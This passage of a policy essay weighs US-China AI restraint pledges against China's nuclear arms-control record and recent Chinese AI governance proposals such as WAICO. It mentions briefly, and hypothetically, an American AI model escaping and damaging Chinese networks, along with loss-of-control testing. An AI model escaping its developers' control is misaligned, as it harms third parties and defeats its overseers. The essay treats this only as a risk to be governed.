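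Without such a list, officials who want the pledge to continue will treat a polite speech as reciprocity, and those who want it to end will dismiss a real thirty-day delay as a trick. Private replies also need a rule. The negotiators could write them down and show them to a few named officials outside the negotiating team, who would be less likely to mistake courtesy for agreement.

How much silence should change the estimate depends on how soon a willing government would answer. In the earlier example, 40% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would match a demanding offer. Suppose that nine in ten of those matches would arrive within two years, but only one in ten within sixty days, and that all the other governments say nothing. If American officials start by putting the chance that China is sincere at 50%, sixty days of silence should lower it only to 49%. Two years of silence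 should lower it to 41%.

Silence would be more informative if answers came faster. If private notice beforehand allowed half the matches to arrive within 60 days, silence through day 60 would lower the estimate to 46%. That is still a small change, and officials whose suspicion had grown much more than that by day 61 should ask what else had changed their minds. They could end the delay without concluding that China was acting in bad faith.

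### When agreement comes two years late

In Lima in 2024, Beijing accepted the idea that humans should control nuclear weapons, which it had not endorsed in 2022. Supporters of a pledge might see this as a reason to be patient, but the United States lost nothing while it waited, because it intended to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons whatever China did. The idea was also as useful in 2024 as it had been in 2022, so the leaders could take it up when a meeting gave them the chance.

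A training delay loses value much faster. Two years is about twelve sixty-day delays, and a complete stop for that long would use up the American lead several times over if China continued. The limit would also be outdated by the time Beijing accepted, because it would be set at the largest run completed by the day of the offer.

Washington could deal with part of this by letting the restraint expire while leaving the invitation open. American companies would return to full pace on day 61, and the president would offer to repeat the delay, with an updated limit, whenever China agreed to join. Beijing would then have time to consult its ministries or wait for a summit without the United States losing any more of its lead. A late acceptance would start a new delay, but the two countries would have missed any safety they might have gained by slowing down sooner.

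## China's refusal of three-way nuclear arms talks as a guide

President Trump wants China to join the United States and Russia in negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. Washington's invitation has been open since 2019, and China has so far declined it. The case resembles an AI pledge in one important way, since the stronger country is asking the weaker one to accept limits.

### Seven years of invitations

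Trump said in April 2019 that he wanted an arms deal with both Russia and China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied in May that China would not take part in three-way negotiations. The US arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, later invited China to join US-Russian talks in Vienna on 22 June 2020. China declined, but Billingslea still set out Chinese flags and posted a photograph of the empty seats.

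About two weeks later Fu Cong, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said China would happily join the talks the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, which would have meant scrapping more than nine-tenths of it. He added that he knew this would not happen. Fu also accused Washington of looking for an excuse to abandon New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

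The Biden administration extended New START to 2026 and sought separate talks with China. Officials met once, in November 2023, and the Americans asked for more openness about China's forces and steps to reduce nuclear risks. The talks made little progress, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. In July 2024 China suspended them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

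New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits while Russia and the United States worked out a new framework, and that Trump turned him down. An observer who treats every refusal as proof of bad faith would have to conclude that the United States acted in bad faith too.

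American and Chinese officials also met quietly during 2026, on the sidelines of gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Americans proposed radiation and seismic sensors to detect nuclear tests, and advance notice of missile launches. CNN then reported that the two sides had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. One source in the story, which Scripps News carried as *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, said Chinese officials had raised the idea. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing any such visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

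China's public position barely changed. When Trump raised three-way talks in September, Xi pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals. On 16 October, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao reported.

A month later Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries. In their joint text, which the Chinese government published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no limits and gave no timetable. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Officials from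 these three countries, Britain and France had held occasional nuclear talks since 2010, so Beijing conceded little by agreeing to another dialogue.

Xiaodon Liang pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that Xi's published remarks that day left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. The same day, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. If he meant 2,000 of the 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile, the United States would keep 1,700, nearly three times as many as China has now. That is a far milder condition than Fu's. But no Chinese account confirms the offer, and Trump may have been paraphrasing freely.

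The warhead numbers below are estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Totals include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, while the military stockpile includes only warheads available for use.

| Country | Total, January 2019 | Total, January 2026 | Stockpile, January 2019 | Stockpile, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,185 | 5,042 | 3,800 | 3,700 |
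| Russia | 6,500 | 5,420 | 4,330 | 4,400 |
| China | 290 | 620 | 290 | 620 |

The Indian Express' *Top 9 nuclear-armed countries in 2026* (2026) lists the totals for 2026, and NDTV's *India Adds More Nuclear Warheads* (2026) gives the stockpiles. The American stockpile was thirteen times the size of China's when Trump made his first proposal and is now six times as large. The American and Russian totals have fallen mostly because the two countries dismantled weapons that had already left service.

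### Two readings of the refusal

One reading of China's refusal is that it rejects limits as long as it is behind and uses the time to build. The other is that it objects to terms that would lock in its inferiority and to inspections that would make a small force easier to attack.

China would probably turn down what Washington has offered under either reading, so its refusals are only weak evidence for one over the other. If the two readings start out equally likely, and China would refuse a given invitation 95% of the time under the first and 85% of the time under the second, one refusal raises the probability of the first only to 53%. Five independent refusals would raise it to 64%, but they should count as one if spokespeople have just been repeating a single decision made in Beijing.

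The build-up is better evidence for the first reading, because China expanded its arsenal while telling Washington that the arsenal was too small to discuss. In its 2025 report to Congress, the Pentagon estimated that China had about 200 warheads at the start of the decade and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus, which drew on Bloomberg. SIPRI's estimate for 2020 was already 320, so the size of the growth depends partly on which estimate is used.

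Beijing has also changed its conditions. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would join in disarmament once the two superpowers stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. Both have since cut by much more than half, though they never stopped improving their weapons. By 2020 Fu was asking for cuts down to China's level. An American official could reasonably suspect that if Washington met this condition, Beijing would set another.

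However, China had stayed at a few hundred warheads for decades without any treaty, although it could probably have afforded more. It accepted having an inferior arsenal but would not promise to keep it that way. The recent growth of its arsenal may also be meant to ensure that enough missiles would survive an American first strike and get past American defences. Trump plans a missile defence system, Golden Dome, with an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion over twenty years, according to News.at's *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu* (2026) ("Nuclear weapons stocks increase worldwide, according to SIPRI report"). That system would give even a purely defensive Chinese government a reason to build more missiles.

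We should learn more from what China does after it reaches 1,000 warheads, which would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. If China levelled off there, a wish for a force that could survive an attack would explain the build-up well. If it kept building towards 3,700, the first reading would look right. SIPRI's estimate of China's stockpile rose by only 20 warheads in the past year, but one slow year could easily reflect delays or poor information.

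China's signature of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the best evidence against the first reading. China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature, after carrying out 45 tests. The United States had carried out more than a thousand, so China accepted a limit that preserved a large American advantage in knowledge about weapons design. The same rule applied to everyone, which may have made the disadvantage easier to accept. An international network of monitoring stations could also detect most violations without foreigners visiting Chinese weapons sites.

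China's signature of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has weaknesses as evidence of its intentions. China kept testing until July 1996, after the United States and Russia had stopped, so it finished the tests it most wanted before signing. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and the leaders who signed it left office long ago.

Whether China has kept its word is also disputed. The US government alleges that China carried out a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of TNT in June 2020, the same month as the Vienna talks. China denies this. According to Kommersant, the monitoring system can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, so it may be unable to settle the dispute. If the allegation is true, China kept to the test ban only where others could detect a violation, as an insincere counterpart would. So far this is one side's accusation, and the US mission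 to the UN has weakened its own position by calling the norm against testing "an illusion".

China's no-first-use proposals fit either reading. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 1994 it proposed a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would make that promise to one another. It repeated the idea in 2024 and in a 2025 white paper on arms control. Beijing offers such an agreement instead of three-way talks, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) ("Facing Trump and Putin, Xi Jinping demands total destruction").

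The no-first-use proposal would require almost no change from China, which already has that policy, and it would not limit China's build-up. The United States would give up more, since it reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first to defend its allies. Critics also call the pledge unenforceable. The proposal still indicates that Beijing prefers a common rule about how countries use nuclear weapons rather than a limit on how many they have.

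China probably wants a larger force before it accepts any limit, but the evidence doesn't show that it also wants equality. If Trump's account of the 2,000-weapon condition is accurate, China doesn't insist on equality. The Taiwan suspension fits neither reading very well. It suggests that even a government willing to discuss nuclear risks may stop talking when it wants to punish Washington for something else.

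### How far the analogy to AI holds

The United States has six times China's usable warheads and, on Epoch AI's estimate, about seven times its AI compute. But the warhead gap would take far longer to close. To have 1,000 warheads by 2030, China would need to add about 95 a year, and at that rate it would take about three decades to match the present American stockpile. Its AI companies are perhaps six to eight months behind their American rivals. China refused to freeze the warhead gap even though it could not close it for decades, so it has even less reason to freeze an AI gap it hopes to close next year.

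China may also find it harder to tolerate being behind in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country with 300 warheads can deter one with 4,000, provided that some of the 300 would survive an attack. Nobody knows whether a country with the second-best AI would be similarly safe. If Chinese leaders think the country with the best AI will dominate, they would be less willing to accept lasting inferiority, but they could be more relaxed about it if they think a close follower gets most of the benefits.

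A small nuclear force relies on secrecy to survive. According to NDTV, 509 of China's 620 warheads are on land-based missiles, and an attacker could use an inspector's list of their locations to target them. This makes Beijing's objection to openness credible. The same argument is weaker for AI, because hiding a data centre's location does little to protect the models inside it. China might have other reasons to keep AI inspectors out, including a fear that they would help Washington plan sabotage, but its nuclear record would be a weak justification for rejecting every form of AI inspection.

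Analysts can count missile silos from space, but they cannot see which ones contain missiles. A limit on large new data centres would be about as easy to check as a limit on silos, but a limit on training runs would be much harder. China has refused American proposals for limits on nuclear forces, including some that outsiders could partly check. It would probably be at least as wary of an AI limit that required it to let foreigners into its laboratories.

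AI looks more promising where the harm comes from an accident. A false alarm or an unauthorised missile launch in one country could kill people in the other, and Beijing has moved further on this than on any other part of nuclear policy. It has an agreement with Russia on advance notice of missile launches. It also notified the United States before test launches into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, though it refuses to make that a standing commitment. According to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers at Shenzhen.

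Governments can, however, reduce the risk of nuclear accidents while keeping every warhead, whereas reducing the risk of AI accidents might require slowing development itself, because the dangerous event might be the training or testing of a more capable system. If Chinese leaders believe that an American model could escape and damage Chinese networks, they have a direct interest in American restraint and could offer their own in return. Their nuclear policy does not show whether they would make that exchange.

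Beijing might instead reuse its argument about nuclear weapons, that the powers with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. An American first step would meet that demand better than a conditional pledge would. Judging by the history since 1982, however, China might still not follow.

Governments own nuclear weapons, so no company would lose users or investors if China decided to build fewer. Restraint in AI would hurt private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, along with the businesses that rely on their models, which would give Beijing an economic reason to refuse that it has never had in arms control. But companies can also make promises without waiting for a treaty, as Zhipu did at Seoul, and China's nuclear diplomacy has no equivalent.

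### Which AI offers the record counts against

The table matches possible AI offers with the closest nuclear case. The matches are loose, and most rest on a single episode.

| AI offer | Closest nuclear case | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze compute at present levels | Limits that would preserve the present order of arsenals | Refused to negotiate since 2019 |
| Same ban for everyone, mostly checkable from outside | Test ban treaty | Signed after finishing its tests; not ratified |
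| Common ceiling above China's present level | Three-way limit of 700 deployed launchers | Untested |
| Advance notice of the largest training runs | Notice of missile launches | Agreed with Russia; occasional notice to Washington |
| Shared rule on dangerous uses | No first use; human control of nuclear weapons | Proposed the first; accepted the second in 2024 |
| Inspectors inside laboratories | Visits to nuclear laboratories | Disputed |
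| Large American cut before China joins | Cuts to China's level | Untested at that size |

China's refusal of three-way nuclear talks suggests that, of the possible pledges, a freeze would be the weakest test of its intentions. Kimball proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces as a step towards negotiated cuts. A freeze now would preserve the United States' six-to-one advantage over China in usable warheads. Beijing could fairly object to that, as it could to a freeze on compute. A refusal of either would be so predictable that it should hardly change American officials' estimate of China's sincerity.

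China's record on nuclear arms talks also counts against opening any AI offer with broad inspections, and against making a long series of technical meetings depend on calm over Taiwan. Washington could plan for interruptions by keeping an incident channel separate from the rest of the talks, so that Beijing could suspend the talks without closing the channel.

The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the three powers could adopt a common ceiling by voluntarily observing New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed that limit even with every launcher loaded. China might well agree, but its agreement would reveal little about its intentions because the limit would not constrain it. A ceiling on the size of AI training runs would have the same defect if it were set far above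 China's largest run.

Advance notice and rules about use are more promising places to start, although neither would slow AI development. Before the summit, officials had explored an understanding on AI in nuclear command and control, according to Khaama Press' *Trump to Discuss Nuclear Arms Cuts With Putin and Xi* (2026), but the declaration did not mention AI. The nuclear dialogue could still show whether Beijing, which occasionally gives notice of launches, will commit to Washington to do so. If Beijing makes that commitment, a proposal for advance notice of large AI training runs would have a recent precedent between the two governments.

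An offer of equal restraint on new capabilities, checked mostly from outside, is the hardest to judge. China accepted a similar offer in 1996 when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but by then it had finished its own tests and the other nuclear powers were signing too. China might not accept such an offer on AI until its developers had completed a model that Beijing considered good enough. Washington could learn whether that was the obstacle by asking which training run China would want to finish first.

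## Chinese proposals as tests of American intentions

China has made its own AI proposals since 2023, and Chinese officials judge Washington partly by its replies. The proposals mostly concern who writes the rules for AI and who gets to use it. None of them would require either country to train models more slowly, so an American refusal is little evidence of what Washington thinks about a slowdown.

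### Four proposals and how Washington replied

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. He wanted governments to test AI systems according to their level of risk, keep them under human control, give developing countries a larger voice, and discuss an international AI institution within the United Nations. He also opposed using exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before, so endorsing the initiative would have meant condemning its own policy. The Biden administration did not endorse it. Two weeks later, China and the United States both joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

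China had more success with its next proposal, a resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. The United States supported it, as China had supported an American resolution on safe AI that March. The Chinese resolution is not binding and leaves out military AI. It asks governments to promote a non-discriminatory business environment, which Chinese diplomats could cite against chip controls, but the Biden administration evidently found this acceptable.

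In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published on 26 July 2025, China asked governments to share computing infrastructure and open-source AI, exchange information about threats, and work through the UN. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had told American officials in its own AI Action Plan to counter authoritarian influence in the bodies that set international AI rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected all such proposals for the administration in February 2026. He said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", because AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

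The fourth proposal is now an organisation. Premier Li Qiang suggested it on the day of the 2025 action plan, and Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

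Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. That is only partly right, because in 2023 Xi wanted governments to discuss an institution within the UN framework, and WAICO sits outside the UN system. China can shape an organisation it founded and hosts more easily than it can shape the UN.

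Besides declining to join, American officials drafted a State Department letter to the 35 countries and regions that had signed an American statement on AI in June. In the draft, they warned that signatories could not combine the American-led Pax Silica, which coordinates supply chains for chips and minerals, with rival initiatives that made conflicting demands. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

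Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides" (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). AI Central's *Tug-of-War* points out that Pax Silica and WAICO have little formal conflict, because Pax Silica deals with minerals, energy and chips while WAICO deals with standards, training and regulation.

### What the proposals cost their sponsor

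Washington learns little from a Chinese proposal that an insincere government would make as readily as a sincere one. The first three proposals have this problem because they put no limit on Chinese companies, and two of them contain complaints about American policy that Beijing would have been happy to make anyway.

WAICO costs China somewhat more, since it has to run a headquarters and has promised to train people. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, but a country of China's size can easily afford 1,000 a year. WAICO also offers China benefits that a government with no interest in AI safety would want. Analysts who spoke to Reuters, cited in Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, thought China wanted to become a rule-maker and offer poorer countries an alternative to American chips, cloud services and closed models.

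The founding members' aims for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) include wider access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical systems, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet countries. China could make its sponsorship much more informative by using WAICO to adopt a rule that restricted its own leading developers, such as mandatory tests for hacking ability before release.

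Openness is the one part of China's programme that could come to require serious sacrifice. Chinese companies have let anyone in the world download many of their best models, and Xi has presented this openness as a contribution to other countries' development. But according to SAN's *China weighs pulling AI models as US reliance comes into focus*, Commerce Ministry officials have talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. An earlier group had considered a tiered system, in which developers would file a simple form for basic open-source models, undergo security reviews for advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive from public release or confine them to China.

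If China adopted those limits, their scope would suggest whether it was protecting the public or its own advantage. A ban on releasing dangerous models anywhere, including in China, would suggest concern about safety, while confining them to Chinese users would suggest a competitive motive. Making leaks of Chinese AI technology a national security offence, which the officials reportedly discussed, would also suggest a competitive motive. The US government has little standing to complain if China excludes foreign users, since it cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June.

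### Why a sincere United States might refuse

A US government that wanted mutual restraint could still have good reasons to stay out of WAICO. Joining would not slow any Chinese training run, and it would lend American prestige to an organisation that China leads. It might also mean endorsing "digital sovereignty", a principle from a paper China took to UN talks on cybersecurity in July. Chinese officials wrote that all countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology. An American diplomat could hear this as a defence of Chinese censorship.

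The current administration's refusals are also too general to reveal much about its attitude to China. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He would presumably have said the same about a regulator proposed by France or Brazil. He did support international dialogue, and the US and China had agreed to their own dialogue a few days earlier.

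The draft letter is harder to explain this way, because a government that objects only to global regulation has no obvious need to keep Kazakhstan out of WAICO as well. Staying out itself is compatible with almost any motive. A Chinese official could fairly treat the letter as evidence of rivalry. It is weaker evidence about American intentions toward a bilateral pledge, because a government can compete for allies and still want both countries to avoid a dangerous training run, much as American and Soviet leaders competed for allies for decades while trying to avoid nuclear war.

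### Dominance or influence

Chinese commentators usually attribute American refusals to a wish for dominance. In June, a People's Daily commentary accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality" and said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy takes a milder line, arguing that China has repeatedly shown it is open to dialogue by issuing policy documents and governance initiatives, and that people overlook this because they focus on competition over chips and capabilities.

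Trump's remarks to the General Assembly in September strongly support the harsher explanation. He said that "whoever wins" superintelligence is "the group that wins", that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and that he would keep it there. This is fairly direct evidence that he wants the United States to stay ahead. However, he was addressing every country present and would probably have said the same if China had never proposed anything, so it is a mistake to treat the rejection of WAICO as additional proof.

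The usual American explanation is that China is seeking influence over the world's rules. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe Chinese diplomats as on an "AI governance" offensive. China's choice to put WAICO in Shanghai and outside the UN fits that explanation well, as does the absence of any limit on Chinese developers.

Both explanations are probably right, but neither rules out concern about safety. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit partly to gain influence, and few people concluded that it did not care about safety. The two governments' stated principles are also closer than their officials admit. Kratsios told the Security Council that "sovereign nations" would secure a prosperous future, and that other countries' representatives should write their own laws as Congress writes America's. Lin Jian could have said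 much the same in different words. The two governments disagree mainly over who gets to organise other countries, and neither can settle that by citing sovereignty.

### The Yuyuan Tantian conditions

Beijing's most specific demands came less formally, in a social media post by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The post, a long attack on Anthropic, was published on 30 August 2026, about three weeks before the September talks. It set two conditions for substantive talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The two sides would have to jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition", and the United States would have to show that its rules worked equally well against its own companies.

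China Media Group, CCTV's parent organisation, set up the account in 2019 to comment on the trade war. One of its executives has described such accounts as "light cavalry" in the battle for public opinion. They are useful partly because the government can disown them, which it could hardly do with a Foreign Ministry statement. Bloomberg says the account often signals official thinking, so American officials should read it. But its posts cannot commit the Chinese government to anything, and Beijing would have no obligation to respond if Washington met both conditions.

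The September talks are the best evidence of how firm the conditions were. He Lifeng met Bessent and agreed to a dialogue even though the United States had not publicly satisfied either condition. Chinese leaders may have meant the post as an opening position, or as a way to show domestic readers that they were not giving in. Or they may not have considered the talks substantive, in which case the conditions could return.

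The first condition is supported by more authoritative sources than the account itself. In his speech at the Shanghai conference in July, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, as reported in InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) ("29 countries agree on a new organisation for international AI cooperation"). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar point in May, warning against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange, according to AI Safety in China.

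Most Americans would accept the distinction in principle, but each government calls its own grievance a security threat. American officials issued a cybersecurity warning about Chinese distillation of American models, while China's Commerce Ministry treats distillation as ordinary business. China's industry ministry said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a security backdoor that could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic would probably say that any such check on users' location or identity enforces its ban on Chinese-controlled customers, which it justifies on national security grounds.

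The governments could find out how much they disagree by separately sorting the same ten recent cases into threats and competition. Both would presumably call the Hugging Face break-in a threat, but they would disagree about distillation and the sale of advanced chips. The cases both called threats would give them a narrow definition to start from. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests some likely contents, including types of critical infrastructure that both would protect and a voluntary list of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

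### Whether American rules bind American companies

The second condition sounds much harder to meet, because the post asked Washington to investigate its own companies, publish the purposes, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and subject them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress nevertheless called it "mostly already achieved". It argues mainly that the Trump administration has quietly created a de facto licensing system for frontier models. Export controls took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models are exempt from the system, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

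That is a good answer to anyone who thinks American companies do whatever they like, but it does not match the three demands very well.

State attorneys general opened inquiries into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. When the Center for American Progress wrote in September, it was unclear whether the federal government was investigating. The post was mainly about Anthropic, and an inquiry into OpenAI would not address complaints about Claude Code.

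Washington had not met the demand for disclosure. The administration kept its testing framework secret, and people had sued to get it released. Even publishing the framework might not satisfy Beijing. In a post that complained about Claude sending user data home, "identification mechanisms" probably means the tools Anthropic uses to spot users in China. The framework concerns the release of dangerous models, so it may not cover those tools.

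An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models, but it is only one state's law, and the requirement starts in January 2028, more than a year after the talks. Calling it "already achieved" would be an exaggeration.

The restrictions on Anthropic's models are also an awkward example. They lasted about eighteen days, according to AI Central, and they bound an American company and cost it business. But Chinese officials, who had asked for protection from the models, would notice that the US government was instead keeping the models from foreigners. Much of the rest of the American system depends on companies' consent. Bessent said in May, in remarks that Geopolitechs reprinted, that "everything has been voluntary by the companies".

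China does not meet that standard either. Its regulators have more formal power over public AI services than most American officials have, but no independent evaluator has an enforceable right to monitor a Chinese model during training, as Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Washington can reasonably ask for third-party audits of DeepSeek if Beijing wants them for Anthropic.

The condition was therefore partly met at best. It would still be a useful request, because a sincere United States would have few reasons to refuse most of it. Congress and many American organisations already want the testing framework published. If the administration refused even them, Chinese officials would have some reason to doubt its claims about controlling its companies, though it might be refusing only out of embarrassment at how little the framework contains.

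### One request from each side

A September column in Jewish World Review argued that AI talks would succeed if each side could learn enough about the other's fears, and what it was doing about them, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Neither government has made this easy. Xiao admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which has left Washington to shape much of it. Washington has asked China to talk about risks while adding restrictions on Chinese technology.

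In a reciprocal test, each government would send the other a single written request and answer the one it received. A good request would name one act that the other government had the power to carry out and that outsiders could confirm within sixty days. It would avoid chip sales and military secrets, because even a sincere government might refuse those. The two governments would answer on the same day, so that neither had to wait for the other.

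Beijing could ask Washington to publish its testing framework, without details that would help attackers. Washington could ask Beijing to publish the results of hacking and loss-of-control tests on one leading Chinese model before its release. Each government would show the other how it checks its own companies. The table includes two alternatives.

| Request | Who asks | What an answer would cost | How the other side could evade it |
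|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the American testing framework | China | Secrecy, and embarrassment if the rules are weak | Remove everything specific |
| Add no technology restrictions in the thirty days before a dialogue | China | A short delay in new rules | Announce them on day 31 |
| Publish dangerous-capability tests of one Chinese model | United States | Embarrassment, and possibly a delayed release | Choose easy tests |
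| Describe one serious past incident at a Chinese laboratory | United States | Embarrassment for the company and its regulator | Choose a minor incident |

The second request resembles a proposal by Xiao, who wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The November chip rule shows that Washington has not adopted her advice. The last request would give the incident channel its first real use and help settle which incidents it covers.

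To prevent the evasions in the table, the side making the request would write down beforehand what a satisfactory answer had to include. For the Chinese model, that might mean tests by a laboratory independent of the developer, covering a list of dangers both governments had seen. The receiving side could offer one substitute if the request involved something it could not reveal. A counter-demand, such as "lift the chip controls first", would count as a refusal.

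A single exchange would not change either side's opinion much. Suppose, for illustration, that each starts with a 50% estimate that the other is sincere, and that 70% of sincere governments and 40% of insincere ones would give a satisfactory answer. A satisfactory answer would raise the estimate to 64%, and failure to give one would lower it to 33%. Three satisfactory answers in a row would raise it to 84% if they were independent, but they would not be fully independent, because an insincere government that had decided to look cooperative would give all three. The requests would therefore have to become more demanding each time, until they reached something an insincere government would not want to give up.

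If a court or Congress forces the US administration to publish its framework, Beijing will learn nothing about the administration's intentions from the publication. Beijing would then need to request something else, and it could choose something that nobody in Washington was already demanding, such as letting a Chinese specialist question the people who tested an American model.
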